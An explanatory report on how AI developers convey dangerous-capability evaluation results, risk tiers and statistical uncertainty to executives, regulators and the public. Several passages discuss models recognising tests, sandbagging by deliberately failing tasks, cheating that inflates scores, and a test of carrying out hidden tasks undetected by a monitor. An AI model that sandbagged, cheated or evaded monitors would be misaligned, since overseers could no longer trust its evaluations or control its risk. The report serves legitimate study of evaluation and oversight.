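# Communicating AI Risk Levels and Evaluation Uncertainty to Decision Makers

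## What is reported about an AI model's risk, and who reads it

Companies that build large AI models test them before release for abilities that could help someone do serious harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer networks. They publish the results as prose, scores, tiers and charts. Most readers did not run the tests and could not repeat them, yet some have to make decisions based on the results. Communicating AI risk means giving these readers an accurate idea of how dangerous a model is and how certain that assessment is.

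A capability evaluation is a test of what a model can do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes these tests from studies of what happens once people use a system in the real world. Safeguards are measures that reduce the harm a capable model can do, such as filters that block dangerous answers, limits on who gets access, and security against theft of the model. Residual risk is the risk that remains after accounting for safeguards.

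Most of the reporting appears in system cards and risk reports. A system card accompanies a new model and describes its tests and safeguards, often in 200 pages or more. A risk report covers a developer's models together and presents an argument about how much danger they pose. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, expects to publish a risk report every three to six months. Its *Risk Report* (2026) for August makes eight numbered claims about the danger that a model pursues aims its makers did not intend. The first is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly. The report then lists limitations, the first of which is that the models might have stronger covert abilities than the company believes.

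### From a test to a decision

Getting from a test result to a decision takes several judgments, as one finding shows. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 1, 2026) describes one model in two forms. Fable 5.1 is for general use, while Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and is for vetted users. In two long virology exercises, the model had to design a process for acquiring a pathogen from start to finish. Anthropic regards a score above 0.80 as notable, and the model scored 0.81 on one exercise and 0.87 on the other.

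Those numbers are exact, but they measure only performance on two exercises under one marking scheme, and nobody made a pathogen. They may also come from a different version of the model than the one released. A model that refuses dangerous requests scores badly on such tests simply by refusing, so Anthropic took several of its scores in this area from an earlier version without the usual safety training.

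Experts then had to interpret the scores, and the evidence was mixed. On virology questions that include images, the model scored 0.58, where human experts had averaged 0.221. On a test of designing DNA fragments that slip past the screening at gene synthesis companies, it met every criterion for only one pathogen out of ten. Anthropic now distrusts that test and plans to retire it, because the automatic grading can pass designs that would not work and fail some that might. Biologists who tried to plan attacks with the model's help rated its usefulness at a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4. Two chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0. A model crosses a threshold Anthropic calls CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background to make and use known chemical or biological weapons. Considering the automated tests alongside the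 other evidence, Anthropic concluded that the model's capabilities "may cross" this threshold, but a reader who sees only that conclusion will not know that one chemist rated the model 0.

Next the developer assigns a tier, one of a small number of ordered categories (companies draw these differently). Each tier comes with precautions, so the assignment gives the finding practical consequences. The wording also becomes more definite. In the body of the card, Anthropic concedes that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes CB-1, and explains that it has treated earlier models as passing out of caution. In the executive summary this becomes "we judge that the model has CB-1 capabilities." These claims differ because a company can, and often should, treat a model as dangerous while thinking it quite possible that it is not. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, likewise writes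 in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) that it is "treating" three models as High capability in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, so "High" there should not be read as a measurement.

Samadi (2026), in *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim*, found a similar loss in an older document, OpenAI's report on the persuasive abilities of its GPT-4o model. OpenAI gave the model a headline score of "Medium" and explained underneath that its text had only marginally crossed into that band, while its voice had stayed in the low one. Samadi suspects that people pass on the category more readily than the qualification. That is plausible, but it rests on a close reading of documents, not on a study of what readers remember.

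Once a model has a tier, the developer chooses safeguards. For CB-1, Anthropic lists real-time filters, controls on who may bypass them, rewards for people who report ways around them, rapid responses to new attacks, and security against theft. The developer needs separate tests to find out how well these measures work. Anthropic writes that where the relevant safeguards are already in place, it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed the threshold. This is a sensible way for the company to save time, but it leaves outsiders with less evidence about capability while capability is growing.

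Anthropic believes that, with these safeguards, the residual catastrophic risk from known chemical and biological weapons is low, "but still not negligible." Decision makers probably need that phrase most, but the executive summary omits it and gives only the tier and the safeguards.

Finally, someone decides what to do about the results. At OpenAI, according to Samadi, staff compile the test results into a report for an internal Safety Advisory Group. At Anthropic, a Responsible Scaling Officer determined which biological safeguards an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, should have. Decision makers also weigh factors that capability tests don't measure, such as what the model is useful for and the drawbacks of waiting. Outsiders usually get the system card with the model, after the company has decided to release it.

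Outside evaluators also report findings back to the developer before release. The biosecurity group SecureBio got early access to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, 2026, and sent preliminary findings four days later. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says that an early variant with its external biological filters switched off rarely refused requests for help in evading DNA screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every such request, and released the model on November 17. Variants with the full production safeguards had refused throughout, so the update repaired an inner layer of protection. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) gives the model's biological and chemical rating as High. No such capability tier could have reflected the repair, which changed only what the model would agree to do.

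### Capability, residual risk and confidence

A system card makes three kinds of statement: what the model can do, how much risk remains after safeguards, and how sure the assessors are. Readers can easily confuse them, partly because developers put them in the same paragraph and sometimes in the same sentence. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 show why capability and risk need to be distinguished. They are the same model and have identical capabilities, but they pose different risks because they have different safeguards and are available to different people.

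Sorting the executive summary of the September 1 card into the three statements gives this:

| Subject | What the model can do | Risk that remains | How sure Anthropic is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Reaches CB-1; falls short of CB-2 (novel weapons) | No level in the summary | "Some uncertainty" |
| Automated AI research | Well below Anthropic's own researchers and engineers | Low | No explicit statement; outside tests agreed |
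| Unintended behavior by the model | Among the best Anthropic has tested at covert side tasks | Low, up from very low | Less sure than before |
| Cyberattacks | Strongest of any Claude model so far | No level; no critical way around the safeguards found | No explicit statement |
| Influence campaigns | Score in the range tied to a manipulation threshold | No level | Inconclusive |

Most of the gaps are in the risk column. Anthropic gives a risk level for two of the five subjects, and a hurried reader will probably infer the others from the capability column, taking "strongest cyber capabilities" to mean "greatest cyber risk." That might be right, but greater capability doesn't necessarily mean greater risk. In the influence row, the score is in the danger range, but Anthropic calls the result inconclusive because the test seems too easy to separate strong models and the people being influenced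 were simulated. Both the score and the caveat are honest reporting, but quoting either alone would mislead.

In the row on unintended behavior, Anthropic raised the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity testing came to light. Greater uncertainty can be a good reason to raise a risk level, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 if a company's safety tests are sound and 1 in 20 if they are misleading. An assessor who puts a 1% chance on the tests being misleading gets an overall risk of about 0.15%. Raising that 1% to 10% brings the overall risk to about 0.59%, nearly four times as high, even though the model hasn't changed. But a reader who sees only the new label cannot tell whether the model got worse or the assessors became less sure. The difference matters because a worse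 model may need stronger safeguards, while less certain assessors may need better tests.

Labels this close together are also easy to get wrong. On June 25, 2026, Anthropic (2026) corrected the executive summary of the card for the previous pair of models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The summary had described alignment risk, the company's name for this kind of danger, as "low", while the body of the card described it as "very low". In September, Anthropic reported a rise from "very low" to "low", which could have puzzled anyone who had read only the uncorrected summary, where the risk was already "low".

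A developer's risk rating can also seem more certain than it is when the developer cites outside testers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which followed on September 22, places the model below the company's threshold for automating AI research and adds that external testing produced consistent findings. One of the testers was METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models. METR (2026) describes its evaluation as preliminary. It had access for ten business days, used five tasks to test capabilities, and gave Anthropic the chance to review and edit the summary. METR also states that it did not set out to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. Its findings do support Anthropic's view, but they are much weaker evidence than independent confirmation that the model is below the threshold.

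### Three audiences

Executives at AI companies decide whether to train a model further, release it, or delay, so they need to know the residual risk under the safeguards they plan to use. They are also the only readers who can do much about uncertainty in an assessment, because they can order more tests. It is especially useful to tell them when a result is uncertain and two more weeks of testing would settle it, which a risk tier alone can't convey.

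Regulators decide whether to accept a developer's account, question it, or restrict the model, but they mostly see what the developer chooses to show them. The law increasingly sets a minimum for what developers must disclose. Anthropic, for example, has a compliance framework that covers California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. To question a claim, a regulator must be able to retrace how the developer reached it. Samadi's list of what should stay visible serves this purpose well: what exactly the developer tested, what it compared the result with, which rule it used to assign a tier, whether safeguards were on, and what remains uncertain.

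Members of the public decide whether to trust a company, whether to use its products, and which rules to support. Few of them will open a 200-page card, so developers now write shorter documents for them. On its Transparency Hub, a website of plain-language summaries, Anthropic (2026) explains in one sentence that it moved from "very low" to "low" because recently disclosed incidents "made us less certain." This explanation is clearer than many technical accounts. OpenAI had a harder task in its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, which was to tell ordinary users that the model they were about to get was the company's first to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI explains that a model at this level, given the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step, and then describes the protections it has strengthened.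 Readers who stop at the word "Critical" will miss this explanation and reasonably wonder why the model is on sale.

### Informing and persuading

Some displays are meant to inform, and others to persuade people or get them to act. The best design for one purpose can be poor for the other. Designers should judge an informative display by whether its readers can afterward say what the model can do, what risk remains and how certain those conclusions are. An alert telling an executive that a score has passed a preset limit is meant to get the executive to act in time, and it may work better with most of the detail left out.

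Readers can be misled when they cannot tell which kind of document they are reading. Anthropic published a launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), on the same day as the Opus 5.5 card. In the announcement, Anthropic begins its account of safety with the model's record-best scores on the company's main alignment test, and concedes that the model "still has limits." The card's executive summary also reports tests of the model as an agent, without the extra protections Anthropic adds in its products. In those tests, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared and helped with legitimate security work at the highest rate. Nothing in the announcement contradicts this, but a company writes an announcement to win users and picks its facts accordingly.

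System cards can also contain advocacy. OpenAI opens the GPT-5.6 card with the six most important things to know, and the sixth is that broad access to the models will have important safety benefits because defenders can use them to fix weaknesses. That may well be true, but it is also an argument, placed in a list of findings, for the decision OpenAI had just made.

Few experiments have tested AI risk displays directly, so their effect on readers is largely guesswork. Carro and colleagues offer their framework to policymakers as an introduction to the subject, but they tried it on three research papers, not on policymakers. Most of the evidence about readers comes from weather warnings, intelligence estimates, health risks and statistical graphics. Some of this evidence is good, but AI risk differs in an important way. People who see a 30% chance of rain every week can find out over a season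 whether the forecaster is any good, but nobody has a comparable record for a "low" risk of catastrophe.

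## Where the uncertainty in an AI evaluation comes from

A score on a capability evaluation is an estimate of what a model could do across every task that matters, based on how it did on the tasks in the test. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, describe the step from test results to capability as an inference and argue that evaluators often leave its assumptions unstated. Some errors shrink as the evaluator adds tasks, and a confidence interval can show how large those errors might be. But a longer test doesn't reduce the errors caused by weak prompting or badly chosen tasks, and a narrow interval can make a reader forget them.

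In a fictional example, a developer tests a model on 100 tasks that involve breaking into software, and the model passes 62. The developer has set an alert threshold of 75%, the score at which the developer will look more closely or add precautions, and wants to know whether the model is really below that threshold.

### Too few tasks, and tasks that are too alike

Another 100 tasks of the same kind would probably have produced a slightly different score, perhaps 58 or 67. The standard error measures how much the score would typically vary from one such set to the next. For a pass rate p on n independent tasks, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). Here that is √(0.62 × 0.38/100), or about 4.9 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the score, from about 52% to 72%. If the developer repeated the evaluation many times with fresh tasks, about 95% of the intervals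 would contain the model's true pass rate. The threshold lies above this interval, so the model seems to be below it by some margin. Halving the standard error would take four times as many tasks.

Much of the current advice on calculating this uncertainty goes back to *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), which aimed to apply ordinary statistical practice to language model testing. Carro and colleagues cite it for recommending that evaluators treat a test as an experiment and report the uncertainty in its results.

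Many tests of dangerous capabilities have far fewer than 100 tasks. Claude Mythos 5.1 fully succeeded on one of ten pathogens in the DNA-screening test in Anthropic's September card. If the ten pathogens were a random sample, the 95% interval for its true success rate would run from below 1% to about 45%. The virology scores of 0.81 and 0.87 came from two exercises, too few for a useful interval across tasks.

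The 4.9-point figure also assumes that the tasks are independent, meaning that passing one doesn't make passing another more likely. Suppose the developer built its 100 tasks from 20 programs, with five tasks for each. A model that interprets a program correctly will probably pass most of its five tasks, and a model that misinterprets it will probably fail most of them. The within-group correlation measures this similarity. It is 0 if results on tasks from the same program are no more alike than results on tasks from different programs, and 1 if tasks from the same program always have the same result. For groups of m tasks with correlation r, the variance (the square of the standard error) is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)r.

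With groups of five and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 1 + 4 × 0.5, or 3. The standard error rises to 8.4 points and the interval widens to about 46% to 78%, which includes the threshold. The score is still 62%, but the 100 tasks provide as much information as about 33 independent ones. A reader can't tell this from the score and the number of tasks, so evaluators need to describe how they built the test.

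ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test in the same card, shows how large the difference can be. A model receives a flawed version of V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and has to build a working attack. One measure counts complete successes out of 410 runs, but those runs cover only 41 flaws, each attempted five times under each of two sets of conditions. For a success rate of 50%, the standard error would be 2.5 percentage points if all 410 runs were independent and 7.8 if every run on the same flaw had the same outcome. All 41 flaws are also in one engine, so even a very precise result would be limited evidence about how the model would do against, say, a power station's control system.

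### Repeated runs and scores of zero

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model may pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. Repeating each task averages out this variation, but how much that helps depends on the model. If the fictional model has a 62% chance of passing each task, ten runs of each would cut the standard error from 4.9 points to 1.5. But if it always passes the same 62 tasks and always fails the other 38, ten runs would not reduce the standard error at all. Real models fall in between, which is a good reason to report the number of tasks and the number of runs separately.

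Anthropic and the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics built a test in which a model studies measurements of RNA sequences, predicts the results for other sequences and designs new ones. Anthropic reports eight attempts by Mythos 5.1. On prediction, the model did better than the 90th percentile of the human participants, and one attempt beat both the best human and the best earlier models. A model's average result matters most to someone who relies on it for everyday research, but its best result matters more to an attacker who can try again and can tell when an attempt has worked. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts is 65%.

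When a model scores zero, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the test had proved the model incapable, so a different calculation is needed. Suppose the fictional model fails all 50 tasks on a harder test. If its true pass rate were p, the chance of 50 failures in a row would be (1 − p)⁵⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 6%. The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the pass rate is below about 6%. A shortcut for this calculation is the rule of three, which puts the upper limit at about 3/n after no successes in n independent tasks. To rule out a pass rate above 1%, the developer would need about 300 failures in a row. Related tasks weaken this result too. If the 50 tasks came in groups of five with a correlation of 0.5, they would give about as much information as 17 independent ones, and the limit would rise to roughly 18%.

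The rule also applies to safeguards. The updated GPT-6.2 Astra refused every DNA-screening request, but how reassuring that is depends on how many requests SecureBio made.

Developers now publish some of these quantities. In its September card, Anthropic gives 95% intervals for the virology question set and the DNA-screening test, and its charts for the RNA test show individual attempts. It computed the intervals by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing at random from the test's results and recalculating the average each time. Anthropic does not specify in the caption whether it redrew runs or questions. As with ExploitBench, this choice could greatly change the interval's width.

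Anthropic also combines many benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, into a single capability index. Mythos 5.1 scored 161.98 (interval 158.20 to 169.00), and Claude Mythos 5 scored 159.46 (interval 156.30 to 165.46). To get these intervals, Anthropic recalculated the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks. For a simple average, leaving out a random 20% of the items moves the result only about half as much as drawing a whole new set would. If the index behaves similarly, the published intervals are too narrow. They also don't account for errors that affect all the benchmarks at once.

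### Wording, settings and elicitation

Jo and Wilson describe such errors with an equation in which the score on a question equals the model's ability, plus shifts caused by the question's wording, the settings and the context, plus random error. Extra questions average out the random error, but they don't remove a shift that affects every question in the same direction. Suppose poor instructions lowered the fictional model's score by 10 points on a test of 10,000 independent tasks. The developer would report 62% with an interval of 61% to 63%, even though the model's real ability was 72%.

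An evaluator can measure some of these shifts by varying the conditions. Jo and Wilson point out that a benchmark normally has only one wording for each question, so it doesn't sample different ways of asking. With several versions of each question, the evaluator could include that variation in the interval. Settings can matter just as much. On LinuxArena, which tests whether a model can carry out a hidden task while another model monitors it, Mythos 5.1 succeeded undetected 22% of the time with extended thinking off and 13.9% with it on. An evaluator who assumed that more thinking always improves performance would have reported the lower figure.

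An update to the testing software can change which model scores higher. Anthropic revised its version of the virology question set to support newer models' thinking settings. Claude Opus 5 led Mythos 5 by 0.59 to 0.56 on the old version but trailed it by 0.55 to 0.59 on the new one. Anthropic doesn't regard the changes as meaningful for its assessment of weapons risk, and differences this small probably shouldn't affect it. But people often rank models by gaps of about this size.

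Elicitation is the effort an evaluator makes to get a model to show its full ability. It includes the instructions, the tools, and the time and computing power the model may use. Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is, which is the more dangerous error when judging whether a model is safe to release. Anthropic also ran a version of the RNA test that gave models 24 hours instead of two, twice the text budget, and eight graded reports from an earlier model's attempts. Mythos 5.1 did better on every measure in this version, which is closer to how a determined user would work than the two-hour test is.

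Sometimes evaluators suspect that a test didn't bring out a model's full ability but can't confirm it. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below Opus 5 on CoBench, Anthropic's test of finding the causes of real engineering problems, even though staff had found it somewhat more useful for such work. Anthropic suggests that the model may have cut its investigations short. In a later biology exercise with Claude Mythos 5.2, teams ran into significant problems with the product and its tools, according to system card passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Such problems could hide some of what the model can do.

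If a better setup raised the fictional model's score to 70%, the interval would run from 61% to 79% even if the tasks were independent, and the threshold would fall inside it. It is useful for a developer to try several setups and publish the range of scores, but that range can't include scores from setups nobody has thought of yet.

### Models that recognize a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognizes that someone is testing it. It might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging, or behave better on a test of conduct than it would in ordinary use.

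The evidence that models recognize tests is much better than the evidence about what they do as a result. Anthropic examines models' internal activity during its behavioral audits, and a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for whether the model treats the situation as a test. A score of 6 or more means this awareness appears connected to a specific choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema objects that the company gives little or no estimate of the size or direction of the effect on the model's behavior. The objection is fair because the 43% could reflect many trivial changes or a few that undermine the whole audit. The figure also comes from tests of conduct, so it is only indirect evidence about capability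 scores.

Evaluators have some ways to look for sandbagging. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes using an AI to review the written reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5, which helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. The review also caught many cases of cheating, which can raise a score. METR also asked OpenAI to complete a checklist about whether anything had made the results misleading. For a later model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR relied on OpenAI's assertion that training had given the model no incentive to hide relevant information.

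These checks make sandbagging less likely, but they don't give a number to add to the standard error. If the fictional model had deliberately failed 15 of its tasks, its real pass rate would be 77%, above the threshold, but the ordinary calculation would still produce an interval around 62%.

### Tests that are too easy

The fictional model's 38 failures are useful because they show the limits of its abilities. When a model passes nearly every task, the test is saturated, meaning it sets a lower limit on what the model can do but no useful upper limit. Developers often need the upper limit because they justify releasing a model partly by arguing that it can't do certain things.

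By early 2026, METR had few hard software tasks left. Most of the original ones had taken human contractors eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026). Cotra, who works at METR, reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that METR's estimate of the task length Claude Opus 4.6 could complete half the time had an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was useful because readers could see from its width that the estimate relied on few hard tasks.

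In June, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly find an upper limit on the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that had defeated every public model METR had evaluated. METR reported that it could not set an upper limit with these tasks and would need more hard ones to set it from testing alone. It still concluded that Mythos 5 was "likely unable to fully and reliably automate R&D" on leading projects lasting several weeks.

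METR drew on other evidence to reach that judgment. It had seen the model misread subtle instructions on difficult tasks and focus on the wrong measures of success in a separate open-ended research task. The results also fitted the trend from earlier models, and a small amount of further information from Anthropic supported the same conclusion. This is reasonable evidence, but an argument from a trend is weakest when progress suddenly speeds up, which is when an upper limit would be most valuable. METR added that a more confident assessment would require more time, more tests and more information from the developer.

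In its September evaluation of Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on material from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with a staff member. METR supplemented this with a few tests of its own. The model did very well in a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model quickly, though METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had trained it specifically for similar tasks. The model fell short of experts on open-ended research and on judging conceptual arguments. METR again found it likely that the model could not fully automate research projects lasting several weeks. METR also became more confident about the upper limit because of a source it could not disclose, so outsiders have to trust its judgment on this point.

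METR has since obtained much more access, though outsiders still can't see most of what it learned. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on internal company data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and a confidence interval doesn't capture disagreement over what evidence means. In its summary on Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) describes a substantial improvement on tasks with checkable answers. METR still considers full automation of AI research unlikely, but acknowledges that it is uncertain.

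New tests can restore an upper limit for a while. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's latest attempt, which adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one of them, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Anthropic still gets some use from CoBench as an upper limit. It believes that a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scores lower, but the inference that Mythos 5.1 could not replace them depends on the 85% estimate being right.

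Harder tests are also slow and expensive to make. A METR researcher, writing in a personal capacity in *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and easily cost more than $1 million, not counting the cost of designing the tasks. The researcher expects that, at the current rate of progress, by mid-2027 no benchmark made in 2026 or earlier will be able to rule out dangerous capabilities.

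### From test tasks to real harm

Even if the developer solved all these problems and established that the fictional model's true pass rate was exactly 62%, it would not know how much harm the model could help someone do. This is a problem of validity, the degree to which a test measures what the evaluator wants to know. Here the evaluator wants to know about attacks that nobody can ethically stage.

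Evaluators disagree about whether their tests overestimate or underestimate models. METR wrote that AI agents rarely perform as well in real situations as on benchmarks, so it treated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's benchmark results as rough upper limits on its real-world ability. Anthropic warns that its automated biology tests may miss the risk from general improvements that make research more productive. Both could be right, since a model may perform worse in practice than on a test and still help in ways the test didn't measure.

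The participants in a test also affect what it measures. In Anthropic's weapons exercises, Mythos 5.1 gave overoptimistic plans and dismissed real obstacles until someone challenged it. Users who knew how to question its advice caught more of the mistakes. A test with experts may therefore overstate how much the model would help beginners, whom the CB-1 threshold mainly concerns.

Uplift studies address this more directly by measuring how much better people do with a model's help. They can produce ordinary confidence intervals, but they may take months, and the developer may have a newer model by then. Their participants also work on a safe substitute for the harmful task. To turn the result into a probability of catastrophe, an analyst must estimate how many people would attempt an attack, which obstacles the study omitted and whether anyone would stop the attackers. The analyst can report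 the range of experts' estimates, but that range measures how much the experts disagree, and they may all be wrong in the same direction.

In the Mythos 5.2 biology exercise, 13 of the 16 participants in a scenario about viruses that infect bacteria said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Yet no report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. A reader given only the participants' answers would probably think the model much more dangerous than a reader given only the feasibility scores. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the model falls short of CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, but wants the company to explain what higher number would have crossed it.

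## How test results become thresholds and tiers

A capability threshold describes something a model can do, such as helping a novice make a weapon, and no single test measures that directly. Developers choose test results they would expect from a model with that ability, then use those results and other evidence to judge whether a particular model has it. Anthropic's policy, for example, contains no numerical cutoff that would have put Mythos 5.2 over the CB-2 threshold.

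Companies differ in how much they decide in advance about how to interpret test results. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets "indicative thresholds" for automated tests, which are scores chosen beforehand as signs that a model may have reached a capability threshold. The Safety Advisory Group considers these scores along with other evidence, such as expert testing, and makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers the company's Gemini models, uses an alert threshold meant to trigger before a model reaches the level of concern, so that Google has time to respond.

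Anthropic used to specify its tests in advance. It stopped in 2024 because fixed tests might miss new risks or be too cautious, according to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Its best tests also changed too often for its board to approve each one. These are good reasons, but without a threshold set in advance, outsiders can't easily tell whether Anthropic holds each new model to the same standard.

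### What the tiers mean

OpenAI has two tiers, High and Critical, which it defines separately for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A High model significantly increases an existing danger of severe harm, by which OpenAI means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Critical model creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of danger. OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse of a High model before release. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it.

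OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, had a scorecard with four levels: Low, Medium, High and Critical. OpenAI scored each model before and after safeguards, and committed to release only models that scored Medium or lower after them. The 2025 revision removed Low and Medium, which OpenAI said had played no operational part in its work. It also removed persuasion, one of the scorecard's four subjects, because persuasion didn't meet the new criteria for severe harm. Most importantly for readers, safeguards can no longer lower a model's tier, for example from High to Medium. The tier is clearer because it now refers only to capability, but the framework no longer has a matching level for the risk that remains after safeguards.

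Anthropic's policy, now at version 3.4, has four thresholds. The first two cover known and novel weapons. Anthropic's system cards call them CB-1 and CB-2, but the policy doesn't use those labels. CB-1 refers to people with a basic technical background, which means something like an undergraduate science degree. A model reaches CB-2 if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the few hundred specialists whose expertise is now the main barrier to developing new weapons. The third threshold covers models that people rely on heavily and that have enough access and skill at subterfuge to plausibly carry out sabotage leading to a later catastrophe. The fourth covers automated research.

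Version 3, which took effect in February 2026, also changed the consequences of crossing a threshold. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic had originally committed to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations alone.

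Google's main tier is the critical capability level, the minimum set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm if nobody took precautions. In April 2026 Google added tracked capability levels for significant but less than severe harm. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close the model is to the critical level and plans a response. If Google finds that the model is still far from that level and the risk is acceptable, it may move the alert threshold. This is reasonable when the threshold was badly placed, but it means an alert doesn't always lead to new safeguards.

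| Subject | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | High: meaningful help to novices | CB-1: significant help to people with basic technical training | Critical level: help to actors with low to medium resources, causing severe harm |
| New weapons | Critical: helps an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a weapon without human help | CB-2: replaces scarce specialists | No separate level |
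| Cyberattacks | High: automates attacks on reasonably protected targets, or the finding and exploiting of useful flaws. Critical: does so against well-protected systems, unaided | No threshold | Critical level: enough help with high-impact attacks to cause severe harm |
| AI research | High: equivalent to a strong mid-career engineer assisting every researcher. Critical: full automation | Replaces all research staff, or doubles the pace of progress | Critical levels: substantial acceleration, or automation of any research team |

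"Critical" means different things at OpenAI and Google. Google's critical level for weapons covers giving help to actors with modest resources, which is closer to OpenAI's High than to its Critical. A regulator told that a Google model had reached a critical level and an OpenAI model had reached High might think the Google model was more dangerous, even if the two had the same abilities.

The companies also use different baselines. OpenAI judges a model's help to novices against the tools available in 2021, and Google judges it against a world without generative AI. For new weapons, Anthropic suggests comparing against a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Fixed baselines like these prevent a model from dropping a tier merely because its competitors have become more dangerous.

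The companies' thresholds for AI research differ enough that the same model could meet one and miss another. Suppose AI doubled the pace of progress at each company for several months. That would meet Anthropic's threshold, provided AI was plausibly responsible and further acceleration seemed likely. It would probably also meet Google's acceleration level, which requires only that progress speed up substantially. But it would fall well short of the speed test in OpenAI's Critical tier, which requires a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. The thresholds also differ on cost. A model that could replace all researchers at four times their cost would count under Anthropic's threshold, which allows up to five times the cost, but probably not under Google's, which requires roughly comparable costs.

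Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks at all, so the Mythos models have no tier to set beside OpenAI's Critical.

### "Cannot rule out"

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached its Critical tier in cybersecurity. A model reaches Critical if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI had reached its conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests and expert assessment, and had not finished assessing the model when it made the announcement.

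OpenAI took precautions immediately, before any final classification (Help Net Security, *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It isolated test environments, restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent. It also paused internal work that didn't yet meet the new security requirements.

OpenAI's wording soon became firmer. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, says the company "determined that Astra models may have a critical level of cyber capability." OpenAI had still only concluded, as on August 7, that it couldn't rule out that level, but "determined" makes this sound like a discovery about the model.

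OpenAI made the determination on September 1, writing in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it now believed Astra met the Critical threshold. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, the test of attacks on Chrome's V8 engine. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built another version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. On that version, Astra far outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a hardened browser to run commands on the computer and gave an ordinary user account full control of a hardened operating system.

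This is strong evidence because the tasks closely resemble the abilities in the definition. Still, the definition requires attacks on "many" critical systems, and the examples OpenAI published from the expert tests involve one browser and one operating system. OpenAI had to judge whether the ability extends to "many" systems, and an outsider can't check that judgment without the rest of the evidence.

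News coverage then changed the claim again. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI had determined Astra "represents a 'critical' cybersecurity risk." OpenAI had classified the model's capability rather than its risk, and had judged the safeguards sufficient for release the same day.

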